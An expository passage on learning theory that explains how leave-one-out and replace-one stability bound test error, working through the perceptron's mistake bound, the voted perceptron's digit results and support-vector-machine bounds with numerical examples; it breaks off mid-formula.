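# Leave-one-out stability: how a learner's sensitivity to one training example bounds its test error

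## Training error, test error and the effect of one example

A learning algorithm is stable when removing or replacing one training example barely changes its predictions. Stability matters in statistical learning theory because a stable learner's error on new data must be close to its error on its training data. Statisticians were already deleting single observations to estimate error rates in the 1960s. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis used this technique in a 1974 book to bound the error of linear classifiers, and *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) built a general theory on it.

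### The basic quantities

A learner starts with a training set S of n examples, each consisting of an input and its correct answer, called a label. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, use medical images as an illustration, with label 1 if the image shows a certain abnormality and 0 if it does not. The learner takes S and returns a model, a rule that gives a prediction for every possible input, including inputs outside S. A loss function scores each prediction against the true label. For yes-or-no labels, the usual loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the fraction of mistakes. For numerical labels, a common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the true label.

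The training error is the model's average loss on the n examples in S. The test error, or risk, is its expected loss on a fresh example from the same source, and the generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. (Usage varies. Bousquet and Elisseeff call the risk "generalization error", a name that other authors give to the gap.) Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, write out the tautology that follows:

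test error = training error + generalisation gap

Test error is training error plus the gap between the two. The learner can compute and reduce its training error, but nobody can compute the gap from the training set S alone, because it depends on the unknown source of the data.

Examples come from "the same source" when they are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is a separate draw from one fixed probability distribution and no draw influences another. Shuffling a list of i.i.d. examples leaves every probability about the list unchanged, so we can swap a training example with a test example. Stability theory uses this swap throughout. The i.i.d. assumption is strong, and it fails when, for example, a hospital buys a new scanner that changes the distribution of its images. Raginsky and Recht (2026) object in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis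 of Generalization* that nobody can verify the assumption even in principle. They prefer to prove what they can about arbitrary data and introduce probability only at the end.

### Why the training error is a biased guide

If someone fixes a model before looking at the data, its training error is a fair estimate of its test error, because each example contributes an independent loss whose expected value is the test error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent losses is likely to fall from its expected value. For losses between 0 and 1, it implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the test error exceeds the training error by no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With n = 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that margin is 0.039.

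Hoeffding's inequality holds for each rule separately, but its guarantee no longer holds once the learner has used those same examples to choose among rules. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so that every rule has a test error of one half, and the learner has 1,000 rules that each guess at random. Each rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten given labels. If the learner tries all 1,000 on ten examples and keeps the best, about 62% of the time that rule will have made no mistakes on them, though its test error is still one half.

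Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model with the lowest training error in a class. For ERM, we can prove the direction of the bias. Let f be the model with the lowest test error in the class.

1. The chosen model has a training error no higher than f's, by the definition of ERM.
2. The expected training error of f equals its test error, because f does not depend on the sample.
3. The test error of f is no higher than that of the chosen model, by the definition of f.

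So the chosen model's expected training error is at most its expected test error. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) likewise notes that the expected gap is non-negative for ERM in general. In practice, the gap can be measured on fresh data, which *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) recommends using wherever additional data exist. But a fresh test set only measures the gap for one model after training, and gives no reason to expect a small gap for the next model.

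Theory offers two ways around the selection problem, and the better known is to guarantee every candidate at once. This is uniform convergence. With M candidate models the chances of failure add up to at most M times the chance for one, so ln(1/δ) in Hoeffding's margin becomes ln(M/δ). For 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples the margin grows only from 0.039 to 0.070, and it now covers whichever rule the learner picks. (With ten examples it is 0.70, wide enough to accommodate the lucky coin-flip rule.)

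Most classes of interest contain infinitely many models, and for these the VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, replaces ln M. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have d = 3, because they can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot split any set of four points in all sixteen. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) gives the best achievable rates: a learner's test error can come within about √(d/n) of the best in the class, or within about d/n if some classifier in the class is perfect. In the perfect case, the uniform-convergence analysis of ERM gives a bound that is larger than d/n by a logarithmic factor. A more serious weakness is that d tends to grow with the number of adjustable parameters, and Hardt and Recht point out that the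 bound becomes useless once that number exceeds n.

Uniform convergence bounds take into account the collection of models the learner could return, but not how the learner searches it. Bousquet and Elisseeff give the example of the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the majority label among the k training inputs closest to the new one. Its VC dimension is infinite, so uniform convergence gives no useful bound on its error. Yet deleting one training example can affect predictions only in that example's neighbourhood, and in the 1970s William Rogers and Terry Wagner used this locality to bound the rule's error. Their approach considers how much a particular learner depends on any one example.

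### Leaving one example out

The simplest test is to train the learner without one example and measure its loss on that example. The leave-one-out error is the average of this loss over all n examples, with a separate training run for each. Gao and Qian (2026), in *A Minimax Optimal Leave One Out Bound for Bounded Losses*, trace the procedure to Peter Lachenbruch and Ray Mickey, who used it in 1968 to estimate error rates in discriminant analysis, a method of sorting cases into groups from their measurements. Luntz and Brailovsky's *On estimation of characters obtained in statistical procedure of recognition* (1969) gave the theorem that justifies it. Evgeniou, Pontil and Elisseeff (2004), in *Leave One Out Error, Stability, and Generalization of Voting Combinations of Classifiers*, state the theorem as follows: the expected leave-one-out error on n + 1 examples equals the expected test error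 after training on n.

The proof is short.

1. Draw n + 1 i.i.d. examples and pick one of them, example i.
2. The other n are an ordinary i.i.d. training set, and example i is an independent draw from the same distribution. For a model trained on those n, example i is a test example.
3. The expected loss on example i is therefore the expected test error after training on n examples.
4. This holds for every i, so it holds for the average over i, which is the leave-one-out error.

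The n + 1 losses are far from independent, since any two of the training sets share all but one example each. The expected value of their average is still the average of their expected values, because that equality doesn't require independence.

With n examples, the leave-one-out error is an unbiased estimate of the expected test error after training on n − 1 examples, one fewer than the model in actual use is trained on, so textbooks call it "almost unbiased". It can still be far off on any one sample, and Bousquet warns in *Remarks on Statistical Learning Theory* that its variance is hard to control. For example, a learner that ignores the inputs and always predicts the majority label in its training set has a test error of one half when the labels are coin flips. If it has 100 examples and their labels split 50 to 50, deleting any example leaves its label in the minority, 49 against 50,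 so the learner gets every left-out example wrong and the leave-one-out error is 1. Such ties occur in about 8% of samples. In the other 92% the leave-one-out error averages roughly 0.46, and the average over all samples is exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires.

The theorem has been at least as useful for proofs as for estimation. If a learner makes at most k leave-one-out mistakes on every possible list of n + 1 examples, its expected test error after training on n is at most k/(n + 1). Counting mistakes on a fixed list involves no probability, so it is much more concrete than bounding a risk. Raginsky and Recht note that the argument in the 1974 book first proves a leave-one-out bound for arbitrary data and then takes an expectation. Gao and Qian recount that in 1988 David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth found a prediction rule that makes at most d leave-one-out mistakes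 on any n examples that some classifier in the class labels perfectly. This immediately bounds the expected error after n − 1 training examples by d/n, without the logarithm.

### Replacing one example

Leave-one-out error does not use the training error. To analyze the gap between training and test error, we replace an example instead of deleting it, so the training set still has n examples.

Write loss(S, z) for the loss on example z of the model that the learner returns from S. Let zᵢ be the i-th training example, z′ a fresh draw from the same distribution, and S′ the training set with z′ in place of zᵢ. Then

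expected gap = average over i of E[ loss(S′, zᵢ) − loss(S, zᵢ) ]

where E stands for the expected value over all the random draws. In words, the expected generalisation gap equals the average rise in loss on a training example when a fresh one takes its place. The proof treats the two terms separately.

1. S′ consists of n i.i.d. examples and does not contain zᵢ. For the model trained on S′, then, zᵢ is a test example, and the expected value of loss(S′, zᵢ) is the expected test error.
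2. The average of loss(S, zᵢ) over i is the training error, by definition.
3. Subtracting gives the expected gap.

Bousquet and Elisseeff prove the identity for learners that ignore the order of their examples, so every i gives the same value. Hardt and Recht average over i, as above, and so do not need that condition. They also measure the change on the incoming example z′ instead of the outgoing zᵢ. The two versions agree because zᵢ and z′ are interchangeable. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) derives both in a few lines.

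Predicting a number with an average is a case simple enough to compute in full. Suppose a quantity y has variance 1, and set its true mean to 0, which doesn't affect the results below. The learner sees n = 100 independent observations of y and uses their mean, m, to predict every future value. The loss is the squared error, which can exceed 1 here.

A fresh y and m are independent, with variances 1 and 1/100, so the expected squared difference between them, which is the expected test error, is 1.01. The expected training error is smaller because each training observation yᵢ pulls m towards itself. The difference yᵢ − m is 0.99yᵢ minus 0.01 times each of the other 99 observations, so its expected square is 0.99² + 99 × 0.01² = 0.9801 + 0.0099 = 0.99. The expected gap between test and training error is 0.02.

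We can also get the same number from sensitivity alone. Replacing yᵢ with a fresh y′ changes the error on yᵢ from e = yᵢ − m to e + h, where h = (yᵢ − y′)/100, so the squared error rises by 2eh + h².

- The expected value of h² is 2/10,000 = 0.0002, since yᵢ − y′ has variance 2.
- The expected value of 2eh is 0.02 times that of e(yᵢ − y′). The part with y′ averages to zero, because y′ is independent of e. The part with yᵢ averages to 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. That makes 0.0198.

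The sum is 0.02, which equals the gap between the test error and the training error. For general n, the training error is 1 − 1/n, the test error is 1 + 1/n and the gap is 2/n. With ten observations, the training error would be 0.9, the test error 1.1 and the gap 0.2. The leave-one-out error on the 100 observations has expected value 1 + 1/99, or about 1.0101. This is 0.0001 above the test error of 1.01, while the training error is 0.02 below it.

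The identity cannot explain why learners generalise, because it also holds for learners that don't. Consider a learner that stores its training set as a lookup table and guesses at random on any input it has not stored. Suppose the labels are coin flips and no input occurs twice. The training error is 0 and the test error is one half. Replacing a training example raises the loss on the original example from 0 to one half on average. This increase equals the gap between test and training error, so the identity holds even though the learner fails to generalise. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the identity as purely an exchangeability calculation.

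Zhao adds that positive and negative changes in the identity can offset each other. Suppose the lookup table stores the correct label for odd-numbered examples and the wrong label for even-numbered ones, with n even. Training error and test error are then both one half and the gap is zero, even though each example completely determines what the learner predicts for it. The identity also holds for an average over training sets, not necessarily for the one at hand. Uniform stability avoids the cancellation by measuring the largest absolute change that altering any one example can cause, but it is harder to satisfy.

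To get a theorem about learning from the identity, we must separately show that the sensitivity is small, and that argument must depend on how the learner works. For the sample mean, the sensitivity is small because each observation has a weight of 1/n. The perceptron, an early algorithm, adjusts a linear classifier only when it makes a mistake. Deleting an example that never caused an adjustment doesn't change the result, so a limit on the number of mistakes also limits how many examples can affect the classifier.

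## The perceptron: few mistakes, so few examples matter

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, is a learner for yes-or-no labels. Rosenblatt's machine used 400 light sensors to read an image of 20 by 20 pixels, then sorted the image into one of two classes. Hardt and Recht recount that the US Office of Naval Research funded the project, and that the New York Times reported in 1958 that the Navy expected the device to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The perceptron is important in learning theory because there is a limit on the number of mistakes it makes in training.

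### The algorithm

The two labels are +1 and −1, and each input is a list of numbers x. The perceptron keeps a list of weights w of the same length. It scores an input by multiplying each number in x by the matching weight and adding the products, a sum written w·x. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if the score is negative. The inputs with a score of exactly zero form a line through the origin, or a hyperplane when there are more than two coordinates, which separates the inputs predicted +1 from those predicted −1.

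The weights start at zero. The perceptron then takes the examples in order.

- If the score has the same sign as the label y, it leaves the weights alone.
- If the score has the wrong sign or is zero, it counts a mistake and replaces w with w + yx.

An update moves the score on that example towards the correct sign, by an amount equal to the squared length of x. It may move the scores of other examples towards the wrong sign, so the perceptron cycles through the list until it completes a pass without a mistake. The weights w start at zero and change only when the perceptron adds or subtracts an example, so their final value is a signed sum of the examples that caused updates.

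Here is the first pass on four examples:

| Example | Label | Score | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 0 (mistake) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | +1 | 0 (mistake) | (1, 1) |
| (2, 1) | +1 | 3 | (1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 | (1, 1) |

On the second pass the scores are 1, 1, 3 and −2, which all have the correct sign, so the perceptron stops after two updates with weights (1, 1).

### Novikoff's bound on the number of mistakes

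Data are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all the +1 examples on one side and all the −1 examples on the other. For now, the hyperplane must pass through the origin. The margin γ is the largest possible distance between such a hyperplane and its nearest example, and the radius R is the length of the longest input. In *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* (1962), Albert Novikoff proved that on separable data the perceptron makes at most R²/γ² mistakes, however long the list of examples is and however often the perceptron cycles through it.

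The proof compares two measures of how the weights grow. Let u be the weight vector of the best hyperplane, scaled to length 1, so that y(u·x) is at least γ for every example.

1. Each update adds yx to w, and so adds y(u·x), which is at least γ, to u·w. After M updates, u·w is at least Mγ.
2. The squared length of w + yx equals the squared length of w, plus 2y(w·x), plus the squared length of x. The middle term is zero or negative, because the perceptron updates only when the score is zero or has the wrong sign. The last term is at most R². After M updates, the length of w is therefore at most √M × R.
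3. Since u has length 1, u·w cannot exceed the length of w. So Mγ ≤ √M × R, which rearranges to M ≤ R²/γ².

For example, suppose R = 1 and γ = 0.1. After M updates, the weight vector extends at least 0.1M in the direction of u, but its length is at most √M. At M = 100, both bounds equal 10. A 101st update would require a vector that extends at least 10.1 in that direction but is at most 10.05 long, which is impossible.

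Hardt and Recht note that H. D. Block published a more complicated proof around the same time, and that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert credited a simple analysis to a 1961 paper by Papert. All versions of the result are about arbitrary lists of examples and do not involve probability.

For the four examples above, the best hyperplane has weights in the direction (1, 1), γ is 1/√2 and R is √5, the length of (2, 1). The bound is 10, well above the two mistakes the perceptron made. It is this loose mostly because of (2, 1), which never caused an update. The proof uses only the examples that cause updates, so we can compute R and γ from those alone. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), R is 1 and γ is still 1/√2, so the bound is exactly 2.

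*Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) removes the restriction to hyperplanes through the origin by appending a constant coordinate of 1 to every input. The weight on that coordinate shifts the hyperplane away from the origin. The bound becomes (R² + 1)/γ², with the margin γ measured in the enlarged space.

### From few mistakes to low test error

The exchange argument turns a bound on the perceptron's leave-one-out mistakes into a bound on its expected test error. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a bound on these mistakes in their 1974 book. Their theorem, which Freund and Schapire (1999) quote in *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm*, has a short proof.

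1. Run the perceptron on n + 1 examples until it completes a pass without mistakes. Let k be the number of different examples that caused an update at any point. By Novikoff's bound, k is at most R²/γ².
2. Delete an example that never caused an update, and run the perceptron again on the other n in the same order. The original run left the weights alone whenever it reached the deleted example. The new run therefore goes through the same sequence of weights and ends with the same classifier.
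3. The original run ended with a classifier that is right on all n + 1 examples, including the deleted one. The new run has never seen that example, but it produces the same classifier and so gets it right.
4. Only the k examples that caused updates can be leave-one-out mistakes, so there are at most R²/γ² of them among n + 1.

If the examples are i.i.d., taking expected values gives

expected test error after training on n examples ≤ E[R²/γ²] / (n + 1)

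where R and γ refer to the full list of n + 1.

We can check the argument on the four examples by deleting each in turn:

| Example left out | Final weights | Score on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), label +1 | (0, 1) | 0 | mistake |
| (0, 1), label +1 | (1, 0) | 0 | mistake |
| (2, 1), label +1 | (1, 1) | 3 | correct |
| (−1, −1), label −1 | (1, 1) | −2 | correct |

The two examples that caused updates are the two that are misclassified when left out. In general, k is only an upper limit on the number of such errors, because an example that caused an update may still be classified correctly when left out. If (2, 1) is first in the list, it causes the only update, and the resulting weights (2, 1) classify all four examples correctly. Without that example, the perceptron reaches (1, 1) as before and still classifies (2, 1) correctly. The leave-one-out error is then zero, although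 k is 1.

With four examples, the bound puts no useful limit on test error, but it improves quickly with more data. Suppose R = 1 and γ = 0.1 for every sample, so at most 100 examples can cause updates. With n + 1 = 10,000, the expected test error is at most 1%. At least 9,900 of those examples never cause an update, and we could delete them all at once without changing the final classifier. With n + 1 = 1,000 the limit is 10%, and with 200 it is 50%, the error rate of random guessing. Below 100 examples, the bound exceeds 100%, so it places no limit on the error.

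### Requiring a margin during training

Hardt and Recht analyze a variant that also updates when the score has the correct sign but is too close to zero. It counts a "margin mistake" whenever y(w·x) is less than 1, and it stops when no training example produces one. In step 2 of Novikoff's proof, the middle term 2y(w·x) can now be positive, but it is always less than 2. Each update therefore adds at most 2 + R² to the squared length of w, and the number of margin mistakes is at most (2 + R²)/γ². The same leave-one-out argument then shows that the probability of a margin mistake on a new example is at most E[(2 + R²)/γ²]/(n + 1).

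With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, this allows 300 updates instead of 100, and for n + 1 = 10,000 the limit rises from 1% to 3%. In return, the final hyperplane keeps some distance from every training example, whereas the ordinary perceptron may stop with its hyperplane almost touching one. Every training example ends with a score of at least 1 with the correct sign, so its distance from the hyperplane is at least 1 divided by the length of w. That length is at most (2 + R²)/γ, so the distance is at least γ/(2 + R²), or one third of the best possible margin when R = 1.

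The threshold of 1 makes the variant sensitive to the units of the inputs. Multiplying every input by 10 leaves R²/γ² unchanged but reduces (2 + R²)/γ² from 300 to 102 in this example. The reduction occurs because a score of 1 is easier to reach with longer inputs.

### Dimension and margin

Neither bound includes the number of coordinates. Rakhlin (2018), in *Lecture 14*, points out that this number could even be infinite, so a learner can predict well even if it has more parameters than examples or fits the examples perfectly. A bound based on the VC dimension alone would give no useful guarantee in such cases.

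The argument assumes a margin. Some assumption about the distribution is unavoidable. Rakhlin (2018), in *Statistical Learning*, cites a theorem that for every learner and every sample size n, there is a distribution that some classifier predicts perfectly but on which the learner's expected error is almost one half. If the data are not separable, the perceptron never completes a pass without mistakes, so there is no final classifier to analyze.

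Even when the data are separable, the bound can be too large to be useful. Suppose the inputs are single numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the label is the sign of the input. Among 10,000 inputs, the closest to zero is typically about 0.0001 away, so R²/γ² is around 100 million, and its expected value is infinite. Yet the perceptron updates only once, on the first example, and makes no more mistakes. The 1974 theorem handles this case because it computes R and γ only over the examples that caused updates, and uses k instead of R²/γ² when k is smaller. Here k = 1, so the expected test error is at most 1 in 10,000.

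### Processing order

Step 2 of the leave-one-out argument assumes that the two runs visit their common examples in the same order. But Hardt and Recht's perceptron picks an example at random at every step. Two runs with independent random picks could end with different hyperplanes even on identical data, so deleting an unused example might appear to change the result. To prevent this, we draw one random sequence of picks for all n + 1 examples, then remove every pick of the deleted example to get the sequence for the smaller set. The remaining picks are still a properly random sequence for the other n examples, and if the deleted example was unused, the two runs again go through the same weights.

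### From an average to a high-probability guarantee

The 1974 theorem bounds only the average error over training sets, so an expected test error of 1% still allows an error of 10% on up to one training set in ten. Hanneke and Kontorovich proved a bound for the final perceptron that holds with high probability over training sets, using a 2020 theorem by Bousquet, Hanneke, Shay Moran and Nikita Zhivotovskiy. The proof also uses the fact that unused examples have no effect, but it deletes thousands of them at once. Suppose n = 10,000 and at most 100 examples can cause updates.

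1. Cut the training list into 200 blocks of 50 examples. The examples that caused updates lie in at most 100 of these blocks, so we can choose 100 blocks that contain them all.
2. Training on the 5,000 examples in those blocks gives the same final classifier. The other 5,000 examples then act as a test set for it, and it makes no mistakes on them.
3. For any 100 blocks fixed in advance, the chance that the resulting classifier has a test error above ε but makes no mistake on 5,000 fresh examples is at most (1 − ε)^5000, which is less than e^(−5000ε).
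4. There are fewer than 4^100 ways to choose the blocks, so the chance that this happens for any choice is less than 4^100 × e^(−5000ε). Setting this to 0.05 gives ε = 0.028.

The test error is therefore at most 2.8% with probability at least 95%. This limit is almost three times the limit on the average, but it applies to the particular training set used. Hanneke and Kontorovich extend the theorem so that it doesn't require knowing the margin or limiting the number of updates beforehand. The learner counts its updates during training and uses the count in the formula. For 100 updates and 10,000 examples, their version gives a limit of 3.1%. They also note that when the number of coordinates is large, no learner can improve on a rate of (R²/γ²)/n by more than a constant factor.

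### A guarantee from a single pass

Novikoff's bound yields a second guarantee that doesn't require running the perceptron until it stops making mistakes. Here the perceptron goes through n i.i.d. examples once, starting with weights w₁, which become w₂ after the first example, and so on.

1. The weights wₜ depend only on the first t − 1 examples, so example t is a fresh test example for them. The probability that wₜ misclassifies it is the expected test error of wₜ.
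2. Adding over t, the sum of these expected test errors equals the expected number of mistakes in the pass, which is at most E[R²/γ²].
3. Dividing by n, a model picked at random from w₁ to wₙ has an expected test error of at most E[R²/γ²]/n.

This technique, called online-to-batch conversion, turns a bound on an online learner's mistakes into a bound on test error. An online learner predicts each example's label before seeing it. Raginsky and Recht note that the technique is similar to their own method, which brings in probability only at the end.

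The limit is almost the same as for the final perceptron, but it applies to a different model. Weights picked at random may come from early in the pass and may even be w₁, which are all zero and classify nothing. The argument doesn't give a limit for the last weights of the pass in particular.

To get a single good model, a learner can choose among the intermediate ones by how well they predict later examples. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) quotes a 2004 theorem of Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Alex Conconi and Claudio Gentile for this kind of choice. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's test error is at most the fraction of mistakes in the pass plus 6√(ln(2(n + 1)/δ)/n). For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the extra term is about 0.22, so even with 100 mistakes in the pass, the bound on test error is about 23%. The block argument gives 2.8% for the final perceptron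 with the same numbers, but the 2004 theorem also covers data that no hyperplane separates.

### The voted perceptron

Freund and Schapire combined the intermediate models instead of choosing one. Their voted perceptron stores every weight vector that arises during training, along with the number of examples it lasted before the next mistake. Each stored vector votes on the label of a new input, and its vote is weighted by that number.

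The analysis uses a leave-one-out method that David Helmbold and Manfred Warmuth published in 1995. The method picks a number r at random from 0 to n, runs the online perceptron on the first r training examples, and uses the result to predict the new input's label. This puts the new input at a random position in a list of n + 1 exchangeable examples, so the probability of a mistake is the expected number of mistakes on such a list divided by n + 1. The voted perceptron, after one pass, predicts by a vote over all values of r. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the votes are wrong, so a randomly chosen r would give a wrong prediction with probability at least one half. The vote's error is therefore at most twice that of the random choice.

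Freund and Schapire also extended Novikoff's bound to data that isn't linearly separable. For any hyperplane and any target margin γ, an example's shortfall is the distance by which it misses that margin, or zero if it meets it. If D is the square root of the sum of squared shortfalls, the perceptron makes at most ((R + D)/γ)² mistakes in one pass. Their proof gives each example its own extra coordinate, which the hyperplane can use to make up that example's shortfall. No example occurs twice in a single pass, so these coordinates never affect a prediction.

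Suppose R = 1, γ = 0.1, and 100 of 10,000 examples lie on the wrong side of the hyperplane at a distance of 0.1, so each has a shortfall of 0.2. Then D = 2 and the bound is 900 mistakes, or 9% of the list, although the hyperplane misclassifies only 1%. Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove a bound that uses the sum of the shortfalls instead of their squares. It gives 583 mistakes in this example, but neither bound is always smaller.

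### Results on handwritten digits

Freund and Schapire tested the method on 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, with one perceptron for each digit. No hyperplane came close to separating the digits using the raw pixels. The perceptrons kept making mistakes, and ten passes took about six days. The vote still misclassified 8.1% of the test images.

Results improved greatly when each perceptron also received products of pixels as inputs. Products of up to five of the 784 pixels give about 2.5 trillion coordinates, but the perceptron never has to compute them individually. Its weights are a signed sum of examples, so it needs only the inner products of pairs of expanded inputs, which a formula called a kernel, here (1 + x·x′)⁵, gives directly. The number of coordinates doesn't enter the mistake bound, but R and γ now refer to the expanded inputs, so the expansion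 helps only if R doesn't grow too much relative to γ.

With products of up to four pixels, the test errors over all ten digits were:

| Prediction method | After 1 pass | After 30 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Final weights | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Random intermediate weights | 4.6% | 1.8% |

A support vector machine, which computes the hyperplane with the largest margin, reached 1.1% with the same type of kernel. The best system in a 1995 comparison on these images, a combination of neural networks, reached 0.7%.

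The experimental results differ from what the bounds suggest in two ways. The proven bound for the vote is twice the bound for random weights, but the vote did better throughout. The bounds also suggest stopping after one pass, since further passes can only add mistakes. Yet between the first pass and the thirtieth, the test error fell while the total number of mistakes rose from 7,977 to 14,538. Freund and Schapire had no theoretical explanation for the improvement. The mistake count gives only an upper bound on the error, and a smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller error.

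Telling the digit 9 from all others allows a more direct check of the 1974 argument. With products of up to five pixels as features, the data are separable, and updates had almost stopped after 30 passes. By then, about 1,827 of the 60,000 training examples had caused an update. Dividing 1,827 by 60,000 gives an estimated limit of 3.0% on the expected test error. The measured error was 0.7%, so the limit was correct but about four times too high. Some examples caused more than one update, and with the total of 2,150 updates, Hanneke and Kontorovich's formula gives a limit of about 11% at 95% confidence.

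### The later history of the argument

Freund and Schapire wrote that they had only recently learned of the 1974 analysis of the final perceptron, and thanked Vapnik for pointing them to the theorem. Hardt and Recht, who learned of it from Rakhlin, think the argument is probably a decade older than the 1974 book. They infer that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had abandoned it in favour of the VC dimension by the 1970s.

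## Leave-one-out bounds for support vector machines and for classes of finite VC dimension

The perceptron stops at the first hyperplane that separates the data, so its result depends on the order of the examples. A support vector machine (SVM) computes the separating hyperplane with the largest margin, which is the same for every order. This hyperplane also depends on only some of the examples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used that fact to bound the SVM's leave-one-out error.

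### Support vectors

For hyperplanes through the origin, the SVM picks the shortest weight vector w for which every training example satisfies y(w·x) ≥ 1. An example with y(w·x) = 1 lies at distance 1/‖w‖ from the hyperplane, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The shortest w therefore gives the largest margin γ, and ‖w‖ = 1/γ.

Optimisation theory shows that the solution is a weighted sum of the training examples,

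w = β₁y₁x₁ + β₂y₂x₂ + … + βₙyₙxₙ

in which no βᵢ is negative, and βᵢ is positive only if yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is exactly 1. The numbers βᵢ are the dual weights, and the support vectors are the examples whose dual weight is positive. Multiplying both sides by w gives ‖w‖² on the left and the sum of βᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) on the right. Each term in that sum equals βᵢ, so the dual weights add up to ‖w‖².

Deleting an example that isn't a support vector leaves w unchanged. Suppose a vector u satisfies y(u·x) ≥ 1 on every support vector. Then u·w, which is the sum of βᵢyᵢ(u·xᵢ), is at least the sum of the βᵢ, which equals ‖w‖². So u is either longer than w or equal to it, and w is still the shortest solution when only the support vectors are left.

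An example that isn't a support vector therefore cannot be a leave-one-out mistake, and the exchange argument gives

expected test error after training on n examples ≤ E[number of support vectors] / (n + 1)

where the SVM is trained on all n + 1 examples to count the support vectors. If the inputs have D coordinates and the hyperplane need not pass through the origin, D + 1 support vectors always suffice to determine it. With D = 10 and n + 1 = 10,000, the expected test error is at most 0.11%. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, cite a note by Chervonenkis that dates this result to 1966, two years before he and Vapnik announced their theorem on uniform convergence.

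### An inequality for every separable data set

Counting support vectors gives no useful bound when most examples are support vectors, which can happen when the inputs have many coordinates. Raginsky and Recht prove a bound that uses the sizes of the dual weights instead of their number. It concerns the hinge loss, which is 1 − y(w·x) if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The hinge loss is at least 1 on any misclassified example, so a bound on its average also limits the fraction of mistakes. For any separable data set,

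average hinge loss on the left-out examples ≤ R²‖w‖²/n = R²/(γ²n)

where w, γ and R refer to the full data set. This is the form of the perceptron's bound, but here it covers the hinge loss too.

Raginsky and Recht derive the inequality from duality theory, but the facts above are enough to prove it. Let v be the SVM's weight vector when trained without example i, and let ℓ be the hinge loss of v on that example. If ℓ is zero, there is nothing to prove, so suppose it is positive.

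1. Write v as a weighted sum of its own support vectors. Since w satisfies the constraints on all of them, w·v is at least ‖v‖², by the same calculation as for u above.
2. Write w as a weighted sum of its support vectors. Since v satisfies every constraint except the one for example i, where it falls short by ℓ, w·v is at least ‖w‖² − βᵢℓ.
3. The squared length of w − v equals (‖v‖² − w·v) + (‖w‖² − w·v). By steps 1 and 2, this is at most βᵢℓ.
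4. On example i, y(w·x) is at least 1 and y(v·x) is 1 − ℓ. The two differ by at least ℓ, but by no more than the length of w − v times the length of xᵢ. Squaring gives ℓ² ≤ βᵢℓ‖xᵢ‖², so ℓ ≤ βᵢ‖xᵢ‖² ≤ R²βᵢ.
5. Add this up over all i. The dual weights sum to ‖w‖², so the total loss is at most R²‖w‖², and dividing by n gives the inequality.

Step 3 is itself a stability result: deleting an example with a small dual weight can move the weight vector only a short distance.

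The four examples from the perceptron section give w = (1, 1), so ‖w‖² = 2:

| Example left out | Dual weight | Weights without it | Hinge loss on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), label +1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1), label +1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (2, 1), label +1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (−1, −1), label −1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |

The average loss is 0.5, but the inequality gives a bound of 2.5 because R² = 5, the squared length of (2, 1). Examples with zero dual weight contribute nothing in step 4, so we can compute R from the support vectors alone. Then R = 1 and the bound is exactly 0.5.

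The advantage over counting is clearest when every example is a support vector. Suppose each input has length 1 and only two nonzero coordinates, equal in size. One is nonzero for every input and has the sign of the label, and the other is nonzero for that input alone. By symmetry, the dual weights are all equal, and each is 2/(n + 1). With n = 100, all 100 examples are support vectors, so counting them gives a bound of 100%, while the inequality gives 2%. The average hinge loss on left-out examples is 1%, and the SVM classifies all of them correctly.

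### Introducing probability last

The proof involves no randomness. If we now assume that the examples are i.i.d. and that some vector of length B satisfies y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every example the source can produce, then ‖w‖ never exceeds B, and the expected test error after training on n examples is at most R²B²/(n + 1). (The paper prints the condition as y(w·x) ≥ 0, but the proof requires 1. With 0, shrinking the vector would make B, and so the bound, arbitrarily small.) Raginsky and Recht note that this matches a 1989 lower bound for any learner, up to a constant factor, and credit Vapnik and Chervonenkis with proving the inequality in 1974.

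Raginsky and Recht object that nobody can verify the i.i.d. assumption. They also complain that people use the phrase "out-of-distribution" to explain both failures and successes. If a model does badly on new data, people say the data were out of distribution, and if it does well, they say the model has shown "transfer learning".

They replace the distribution with a measure of how far the new data differ from the old. Take a learner that fits numerical labels exactly, using the shortest possible w. For one new example, its squared error equals

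D² × (‖w′‖² − ‖w‖²)

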